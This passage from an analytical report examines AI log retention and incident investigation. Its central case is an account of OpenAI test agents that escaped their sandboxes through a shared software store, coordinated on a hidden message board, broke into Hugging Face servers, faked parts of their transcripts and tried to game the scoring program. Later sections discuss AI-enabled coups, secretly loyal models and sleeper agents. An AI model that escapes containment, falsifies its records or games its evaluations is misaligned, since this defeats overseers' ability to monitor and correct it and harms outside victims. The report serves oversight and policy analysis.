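If the same employee asked the model to summarise confidential merger papers and then traded on the information, the safety software would probably not raise an alert, because the requests would look like normal banking work and involve neither hacking nor biology. The bank would need its own monitoring, and a complete log in its own storage would help. OpenAI's smaller set of records might not include the relevant session.

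The arrangement is weakest if the dishonest employee reviews the alerts or administers the storage, because that person could dismiss a warning or, if nothing blocks deletion, erase the transcript. To reduce this risk, a bank can send copies of every alert to its internal auditors and split the keys among several people. Holding the logs itself also protects the bank against a dishonest employee at the developer, who cannot browse conversations that the developer does not hold.

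### A customer that is the wrongdoer

A company that uses the model to attack others will receive the alert about its own attack. Under EFS, its security team is also supposed to review the transcripts and report back. The company could describe the activity as an authorised test, or delete everything and close the account.

The developer would still have some protection. *Covered Models* states that Anthropic's filters and enforcement systems keep applying to all traffic under the temporary zero-retention option, and that Anthropic may withdraw the option in response to misuse. OpenAI can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against a customer. Either company could cut off an attacker without reading a transcript, but it would have little evidence to give the police or the victims. An innocent customer would also find it hard to contest a decision based on a label.

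OpenAI has another power for serious cases, which it calls Safety Retention. If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, keep the content its classifiers flag, and let people read it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, a warning that a legitimate company would appreciate but that would lead a criminal to stop or move to another provider. The power covers only what the customer does after the notice, so OpenAI cannot use it to recover earlier conversations.

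Letting customers hold their own logs is reasonable for a regulated bank, whose supervisors can demand its records, but much riskier for an unknown company that registered last month. Developers should check who a customer is before offering this option. They should also keep hashes of the customer's records to detect deletion or editing, and require customers to preserve records when asked. A hash cannot restore a deleted conversation, but a customer that cannot produce the matching record would have to explain why.

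### When the warning signs are seven weeks old

In this hypothetical case, an attacker first tests a stolen key on 1 March, and the company discovers the attack 49 days later, on 19 April. The table shows what survives for each retention period if every entry is deleted on schedule.

| Retention period | What survives on 19 April | What survives if investigators ask two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
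| 0 days | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30 days | The last 30 days of the attack; the first 19, with the warning signs, are gone | The last 16 days before discovery |
| 90 days | All 49 days, plus 41 days of earlier activity | All 49 days, plus 27 days of earlier activity |
| 180 days | All 49 days, plus 131 days of earlier activity | All 49 days, plus 117 days of earlier activity |

With 30 days of logs, investigators could see much of what the attacker did but might never learn how the attacker got in. They would also lose a day of evidence for each day they waited, so the holder should suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports a suspicion. The 90-day log includes the first warning signs and about six weeks of earlier activity. Investigators need that earlier activity to establish what was normal for the account and whether the attack really began on 1 March.

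Even if the developer keeps no logs, the customer may have its own copies. Under a 30-day rule, the developer can keep a conversation longer if its software flagged it at the time, but an attack that goes undiscovered for seven weeks probably wasn't flagged. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without explaining why that period should be 30 days.

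Even 180 days would have been too short for the January break-in, which Anthropic found only after its July disclosures. The transcripts that revealed it came from internal use, where the case for early deletion is much weaker because there are no customers' secrets to protect. Cost is no obstacle either. The developer in the earlier example, which handles a million sessions a day, would pay about $1,800 a month to store a full year of logs.

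### What security guidance and privacy law recommend

Ordinary security practice favours keeping logs for longer than 30 days. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to software from the American company SolarWinds and spent months inside government networks before anyone noticed. The White House budget office responded in 2021 with memorandum M-21-31, telling federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in immediately searchable storage and for another 18 months in cheaper storage.

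The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, suggested shorter periods in its 2006 *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*. Its examples are one to two weeks for systems where a breach would do little harm, one to three months for moderate harm, and three to twelve months for serious harm. Thirty days is at the bottom of the middle range. A model capable of running a cyberattack belongs in the highest range, which starts at about 90 days.

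Both documents mainly concern records of events, such as logins and network connections, rather than the full text of conversations. M-21-31 asked agencies to keep complete copies of network traffic, the closest equivalent to prompts and outputs, for only 72 hours. So the 30-month total is a good precedent for keeping the time, account, model and tool used, but a poor one for keeping every word a patient or client wrote.

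Privacy law favours deletion but does not require it immediately. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and gives people a right to have data erased in some circumstances. It sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to justify the one it chooses. In 2021, France's data protection authority recommended that organisations generally keep logs of access to personal data for six months to a year. In American healthcare, Anthropic says its arrangement for complying with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, allows it to keep data with encryption, access controls and audit logging.

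A sensible compromise is to keep content for less time than records of events. If customers kept 90 days of content in their own storage and a year of event records, they would cover the seven-week example and have time to investigate. Developers should keep full logs of their own internal use for at least a year, with exceptions for subjects such as employees' health. A hospital might reasonably keep content for a shorter period, but it should then accept that it will be unable to reconstruct some attacks.

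### The preservation order in The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can override any of these periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete their conversations, and that OpenAI was destroying evidence by honouring those deletions. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

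OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The court order required it to keep them, even when users had asked it to erase them or privacy law might have required it to. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

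The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve conversations, and Wang approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for conversations from 26 September onwards, except those from accounts that the news organisations had identified. The logs it had already saved under the order remained available for the case. In a separate dispute over evidence, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

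For the roughly four and a half months that the general order lasted, the company had to store indefinitely data that it would otherwise have deleted under its 30-day policy, affecting millions of people who were not part of the case. Customers of any AI company can expect its retention period to hold only if no court intervenes. Only data that a company never stored is exempt from such an order.

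Access to customer-held logs in lawsuits is less certain. A court can order a customer such as a bank to produce its own records, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither developer has addressed whether someone suing the developer could obtain them. In American civil cases, a party must produce documents within its "control", which can include documents that somebody else stores for it, so the answer may depend on the contract. If the contract lets a developer freeze or retrieve a customer's logs, the developer can investigate a dishonest customer more easily, but someone suing the developer would also have a stronger argument for obtaining honest customers' logs.

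## Using logs to investigate a security incident

Once investigators have the logs, they have to work out what happened while colleagues are still trying to stop the intrusion. The order of the work matters because rushing a repair can destroy evidence, but delaying it gives the intruder more time.

| Step | What the team does | What it needs from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that something is wrong | Alerts that reach a person, with enough context to judge them |
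| Contain | Stops the activity and cuts off access | An up-to-date list of running jobs, model copies and accounts |
| Preserve | Copies the evidence before repairing anything | Storage that the intruder cannot alter, and a halt to routine deletion |
| Reconstruct | Works out who did what, and in what order | A time for every action, and links between agents, messages and commands |
| Find the full extent | Looks for the same behaviour elsewhere | Months of older logs from every platform |
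| Notify | Warns the people affected | The outside systems and accounts that the agents reached |
| Let outsiders check | Gives independent investigators the evidence | Raw records, and an explanation of how the company selected them |
| Correct | Repairs the cause and tests the repair | Records from before and after the change |

The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report about it on 26 August, and two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published theirs the same day.

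### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. To pass a task, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and put the agents in separate sandboxes without internet access. But the agents could install software from a shared store, which could reach the internet.

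The agents used the store to leave messages for one another and then to get online. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public and used them with previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

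Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents had found a way to work out the flags without exploiting the programs, but their written reasoning indicates that they expected the scoring program to check how they got the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

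### The warnings before 19 July

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools noticed parts of this activity several times before anyone stopped it.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
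| 5 July | The store had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the store's accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

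The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

People had already seen the message board in May and again in June, so more logging would not have solved this problem. The July responders lacked a shared record of earlier alerts and decisions. With one, they could have searched for the store's name and found both warnings.

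Better monitoring might also have helped, since the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the incident is an easy test of that system because OpenAI had already used hindsight to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert might not have been enough either, because people received the 27 June alarm in time and misjudged it.

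### Containing the agents and keeping the evidence

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The attack on Hugging Face had ended days earlier, but during this delay of five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox.

Over the following hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use. The checkpoint field in a usage log would help a team find versions that a shutdown missed.

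OpenAI rightly preserved the first compromised store's storage on 5 July before rebuilding it. The rebuild cleared the message board from the live system, and the agents made a new one within three days.

The evidence from the second board is slightly less reliable. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights and could have altered it. Wijk and colleagues think that unlikely but cannot rule it out. If an outside body had held daily hashes of the board's contents, they could have checked for changes. The secrets the agents read also included credentials for the security monitoring tool. A developer should therefore keep a copy of its logs where no account in the research network can delete it.

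Some agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to fake them and found one that made a different command appear in place of the real one. METR's team estimates that over 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such fakes, all of them small experiments. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true only if those graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, and neither report explains whether they do. The safest record of a command is one made by the system that carries it out, where the agent can't change it.

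### Reconstructing the attack from two companies' records

OpenAI could not have identified the victim as quickly from its own logs alone. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server.

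Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded attack events. According to The Record, the company's security team tried to analyse them with frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. METR's investigators had the same difficulty until OpenAI gave them a version without those filters. Victims cannot count on getting such access. Developers should arrange in advance for victims' security teams to use an unfiltered model, because applying for an exception during an attack would give the attackers more time.

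METR's transcripts included approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and found that one agent was a major coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

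An ordinary log of parent and child agents would have missed these relationships, because OpenAI had launched the agents separately and they began giving one another work through a channel nobody had designed. Investigators could find the links only because the messages and the agents' raw reasoning had both survived.

The reconstruction also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks online, but METR's team concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. If so, a developer that only hid the answers better would not remove the main reason for the attack.

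### Searching months of older logs

After the attack, OpenAI had to find out whether its agents had done similar things elsewhere. Two months after the first disclosure, it was still working out the full scope of their activity, as Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*.

The number of known incidents rose quickly in the autumn. On 17 September OpenAI disclosed six more, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Eight days later it disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical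 but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The search was slow partly because there was so much data to review. *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports roughly 50 petabytes, or 50,000 terabytes. The trade site Auton AI News reported that the review cost $500,000 a day, in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026). At $25 per terabyte, storing that much data would cost $1.25 million a month, and reviewing it at the reported rate would cost about $15 million a month.

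Anthropic's records also held evidence of break-ins for months before anyone searched them closely. Calcalist reported that the three break-ins the company disclosed in July dated back to April.

A company that doesn't read its logs as they come in can still use them to investigate an incident afterward, but it can't interrupt the incident. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its task and took steps to deceive someone. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case "if applied". This is encouraging about today's logs, though a list of known incidents can't include any that an agent hid successfully.

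Outsiders found some of OpenAI's incidents through third-party records. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had identified more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions.

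A developer can test its own search against incidents that outsiders find. If the search missed one, someone should establish whether the log lacked the activity or the reviewers overlooked it. The developer should improve its logging if the activity was not recorded, and search all the older data again if reviewers overlooked it.

### Warning the people affected

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on 20 July, nine days after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself. A smaller organisation might not have, and an attacker can keep using stolen credentials until their owner replaces them.

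By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its misaligned agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These organisations were probably not all broken into, since the incidents varied widely. For example, agents used publicly available keys to read data from the US Census Bureau and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (Constantin, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, 2026).

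A developer should send a short first notice as soon as its logs show a credible match, even if it cannot yet explain the cause. The recipient can change its passwords and protect its own logs while the developer continues to investigate.

People should check which events a company's reassurances cover. In August OpenAI said that the July activity had not affected its customers' data. In September it disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The August statement concerned only the Hugging Face incident, so it may have been true, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that no agent had exposed anyone's data. Seetharaman and colleagues reported that OpenAI declined to say when the images were posted or whether they showed real people.

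### What an outside investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving investigators the activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They need this range of evidence because an incident can have several causes. The model's training may have encouraged the behaviour, someone may have planted malicious instructions in a page the agent read, or the agent may have misunderstood the request.

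METR published its own list of questions on 28 July 2026, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Its August report covers six close equivalents:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, in sequence
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together.

OpenAI asked METR to add a seventh subject, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. Three subjects from METR's original list were left out: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Studying these would have required logs from other tests, a working copy of the model and its training records.

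OpenAI also excluded from the inquiry the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and its own investigation and repairs. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, so it could not examine the first message boards in May or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

### Six days on site

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request datasets but had no direct access to the infrastructure data, and they could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model.

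On the first two visits, the investigators worked mainly from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The larger set changed their understanding considerably. For example, they had thought a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was the coordinating agent's name. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a poorer account.

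Six days was too little time for the investigators to read all the evidence themselves. Each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. So they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an incident in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but acknowledged that they might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied.

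| Limit on the inquiry | Conclusions it weakens |
|---|---|
| AI agents did most of the reading | The agents' motives, how deceptive they were and how well they worked together |
| No way to run the main model | Whether the agents would have gone further in another situation |
| No direct access to infrastructure data | That the records were complete and no agent had secretly altered them |
| A narrow range of dates | Where the behaviour came from and how common it was |
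| Safeguards and repairs out of scope | That OpenAI has fixed the problem |

The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable. The investigators had the contents of the main board and traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts. They estimate that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also had the agents' raw reasoning, which is strong evidence that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task.

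OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that it worried the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected some of its judgement calls.

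*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but objects that the company decided who investigated and what they saw. METR's team calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It was better than an internal inquiry alone, and OpenAI supplied more data when asked. But OpenAI excluded the subjects most likely to embarrass it, such as why staff let the run continue in June. After an incident this serious, someone other than the developer should set the scope. The embedded evaluators who have since begun work at OpenAI could at least start investigating sooner, though their agreements cover other questions.

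### OpenAI's changes to monitoring and response

OpenAI is expanding the monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and wants to cover every job in which a model has tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most severe alerts, it will page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

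This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the staff on call confirmed that the activity behind the alarm was real but let the run continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. OpenAI was still developing the severity levels in August.

OpenAI was also building tools to stop tests across the company by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answered a page. A new procedure is meant to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause work. OpenAI has also tightened the sandboxes and network controls so that agents have fewer ways out if a monitor fails.

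OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one training run, more serious unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent over time. OpenAI found this by reviewing old reasoning logs, so these logs can help correct a model as well as explain what it did. No outsider checked that finding during the August inquiry.

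Future investigators will also need to be able to read models' reasoning. In a letter to OpenAI published on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that changes at the company could make it harder to "perform the same investigations" again (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked for answers by 24 September and called for mandatory independent audits. Before changing how its models reason or what it records, a developer could replay a past incident and check whether investigators could still reconstruct it.

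### What incident reporting laws cover

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the attack to a state AI regulator. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, examines California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of the same four kinds of incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as injury or death, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

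The fourth kind requires no injury. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition is arguably met, because ExploitGym tests hacking ability and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August reports strengthen the case for deception, since agents had faked parts of their transcripts. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated scoring. A regulator would have to decide whether deceiving a scoring program counts.

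The risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet. The attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk a little. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often have to investigate to establish these facts, when a report is meant to tell them that they need to investigate. For example, the evidence of faked transcripts became public five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, through inquiries that none of these laws required.

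Even for a reportable incident, the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. An agency would not learn from these how the agents escaped or who had seen the earlier warnings.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security, including those involving unreleased models. An agency could update this list and demand further evidence. To keep the burden reasonable, a developer could send a simple notice first and a full report after containing the incident. It could combine less urgent cases in periodic reports, with confidential details protected.

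This is a better trigger than proof of deception or catastrophic risk, but it would bring in many more reports. An agency that received notices about more than 100 affected organisations would need staff or outside investigators who could read logs. Arnold and Llerena also want states to share reports with federal officials, and note that some state laws restrict sharing companies' assessments of internal use.

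The courts may obtain more of the evidence than the reporting laws would have. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The warnings in May and June are directly relevant to that claim, and the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce its records of them. OpenAI disclosed those warnings voluntarily, so other developers may now hesitate to disclose theirs unless the law requires it.

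## Limiting the power of those who read the logs or command the models

The records that California may obtain from OpenAI could show which employees knew about the agents' message board and what they did about it. That would help a court, but it would also help a manager looking for someone to blame. Monitoring gives the people who read the logs new information about others, and any gap in it lets someone use a powerful model unseen.

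If a developer does not monitor internal use, its chief executive could ask an unreleased model to find flaws in a competitor's network, or to plan a campaign against a senator who wants regulation. Without AI, the executive would need several employees to help, and one of them might refuse or tell a journalist. An official with unmonitored access could use a model against political opponents in the same way.

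Logging everything exposes the secrets of customers and staff to whoever reads the logs. When a customer organization holds its own logs, people inside it can still read them.

Whoever controls the monitoring can read other people's records and turn off the logging of their own use. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) predicts that chief executives could demand unmonitored access on the grounds that it would make them more productive or reduce legal liability, and that heads of state could demand it for national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse a powerful boss who gave a reason that sounded legitimate.

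### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, writes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that various military commanders refused orders during South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, and that this probably prevented something worse. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this protection.

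A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. This could begin without any plan for a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, and managers reject further ethical limits because those limits would slow the work. If no law forbade it, the AI engineers would then obey an instruction to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive.

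A model with a secret loyalty could appear to serve everyone while working for one person. If it helped build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might buy a model several generations later. The army's tests might then come too late to detect the loyalty, because the model would already be good at passing them. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

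Exclusive access to the best AI could give a few people abilities that nobody else has, such as superhuman hacking or weapons design. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and AI that replaces researchers may leave fewer people inside each company who use its best model. Exclusive access also makes it easier to create AI with secret loyalties, since outside auditors would have weaker AI to detect them with.

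Forethought's remedies fall into three groups:

- **Rules.** AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should buy from several developers.
- **Enforcement.** Developers should log internal use and compare it with each user's duties. Auditors should look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that produced it.
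- **More people with power.** Developers should share information about their models' abilities with staff, auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties, and share many of the abilities too.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove some of these protections. It replies that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to have an easy opportunity, and that a leader would struggle to justify removing a safeguard with few drawbacks. This is a fair argument for such safeguards, but it is weaker for those that slow research, because a leader could remove them and plausibly blame competitive pressure.

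### Power that grows inside a company

Stix and colleagues explain why outsiders might not notice one company pulling far ahead. Governments can watch for new data centres and large purchases of chips, but a company whose AI finds better algorithms may need neither. In their example, algorithms normally improve threefold in a year, so the same task needs a third of the computing power. If internal AI raised this to ninefold, algorithms would improve threefold every six months, and the company would make a year's normal progress in half the time. The improved AI could then speed up the next round of improvements.

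They also describe an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to the company's next model, perhaps for a sensible reason such as preventing leaks. The group might start by using the model for company business and drift into using it for personal aims, without the human helpers and paper trail that corporate abuse usually involves. A complete usage log would create that paper trail, provided the executive could not switch it off.

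Power could also shift without anybody intending it. A government that relied on one company's AI for strategic advice might gradually let the company make decisions for it. Stix and colleagues propose that each developer create a board to oversee internal use and a team to enforce the board's rules. They also propose that the developer describe each new system to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally, and suggest that governments could offer help with energy and security in return.

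### How far the argument depends on future AI

Forethought states that all three dangers require AI much more advanced than the models of April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty also depend on governments and armies relying on AI for work that people now do. The paper mostly considers systems that surpass the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons development, including some that could control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

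Some of this is closer to happening than it was. OpenAI's agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack, though breaking into 41 servers is far less than controlling an army. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, which is similar to the speed-up in Stix and colleagues' example, although METR measured performance on well-specified tasks rather than the efficiency of algorithms. According to Forethought, the American military reportedly used Claude in its raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for help with targeting in Iran, but those operations still needed people who could refuse an order.

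Exclusive access is the most realistic of the three today. Developers already use their best models months before the public does, and officials now see some of them early. How much power this gives depends on the size of the lead, and several companies have models of similar strength. Forethought admits it is unclear how far AI will surpass people at politics and persuasion. A three-month lead may make an executive much better at finding software flaws without helping them persuade a parliament.

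The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a coup next year, but it is a reason to build the safeguards early, because a leader who already had exclusive access could block them. Most of the safeguards also help against smaller abuses that need no superhuman AI, such as reading an employee's complaint or giving a friend's company early access to a model. Those abuses are likely enough to justify the safeguards even without the risk of a coup.

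### Restricting access and sharing it

Security experts usually want as few people as possible to have access to a dangerous model, but people can check one another only if several of them have access. If each person able to copy a model's weights had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the risk of a leak would be 1% with one person, about 10% with ten, and about 63% with a hundred. But if only one person had access, nobody could check what that person did with the model.

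Forethought would decide separately for each ability:

| Ability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | Wide sharing would spread weapons |
| Hacking | At first, only those securing critical systems, under close monitoring by several parties | Defenders need time to repair flaws |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, and auditors | Others must be able to detect secret loyalties |
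| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise many independent groups | Sharing does little harm and prevents one side from gaining a large advantage |

This is more useful than a single rule for a whole model. But one model may have all four abilities, so a developer would have to give different users different versions of the model or different filters, and people keep finding ways around filters.

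Developers can reduce the conflict by letting auditors use a model through a monitored interface without giving them its weights. Adding ten auditors this way increases the risk of theft much less than adding ten engineers who can download the model. The auditors could still misuse the model, so the developer should log their requests too.

### Control by companies, governments or several bodies

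Until the summer of 2026, American developers decided who got early access to their strongest models. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Companies know their models best and can cut off a customer within minutes. Because they compete, no single company controls all the strong models, and a government cannot easily take them over for its own purposes.

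But nobody elected the companies' leaders, and they have a financial interest in whom they serve. They are also poorly placed to police governments. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the developer cannot later review how an agency used the model.

A government has a democratic mandate, legal powers and classified information about threats. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the executive order of 2 June is valuable because it creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which any mandatory system would need. But the officials in charge of oversight could also use the models, or their influence over developers, for political ends.

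The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. The government gets 30 days of access before other "trusted partners" do, and it helps choose those partners. If a developer released a major model every 110 days, the figure Gomez and colleagues cite, officials could spend about 27% of the year with access to a model that no one else outside the company had.

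The programme is officially voluntary, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have made licensing mandatory without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the programme is voluntary "in name only".

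Critics on the right came to a similar view. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI limited its release, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, said that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use new models early. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. Choosing early users is different from approving a release, but a developer that has just seen a competitor's model withdrawn may not feel free to refuse the government in either case.

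A company that doesn't know the programme's rules cannot show that officials broke them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had mostly read the unpublished framework by September, while open-source developers had largely been left out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that by mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

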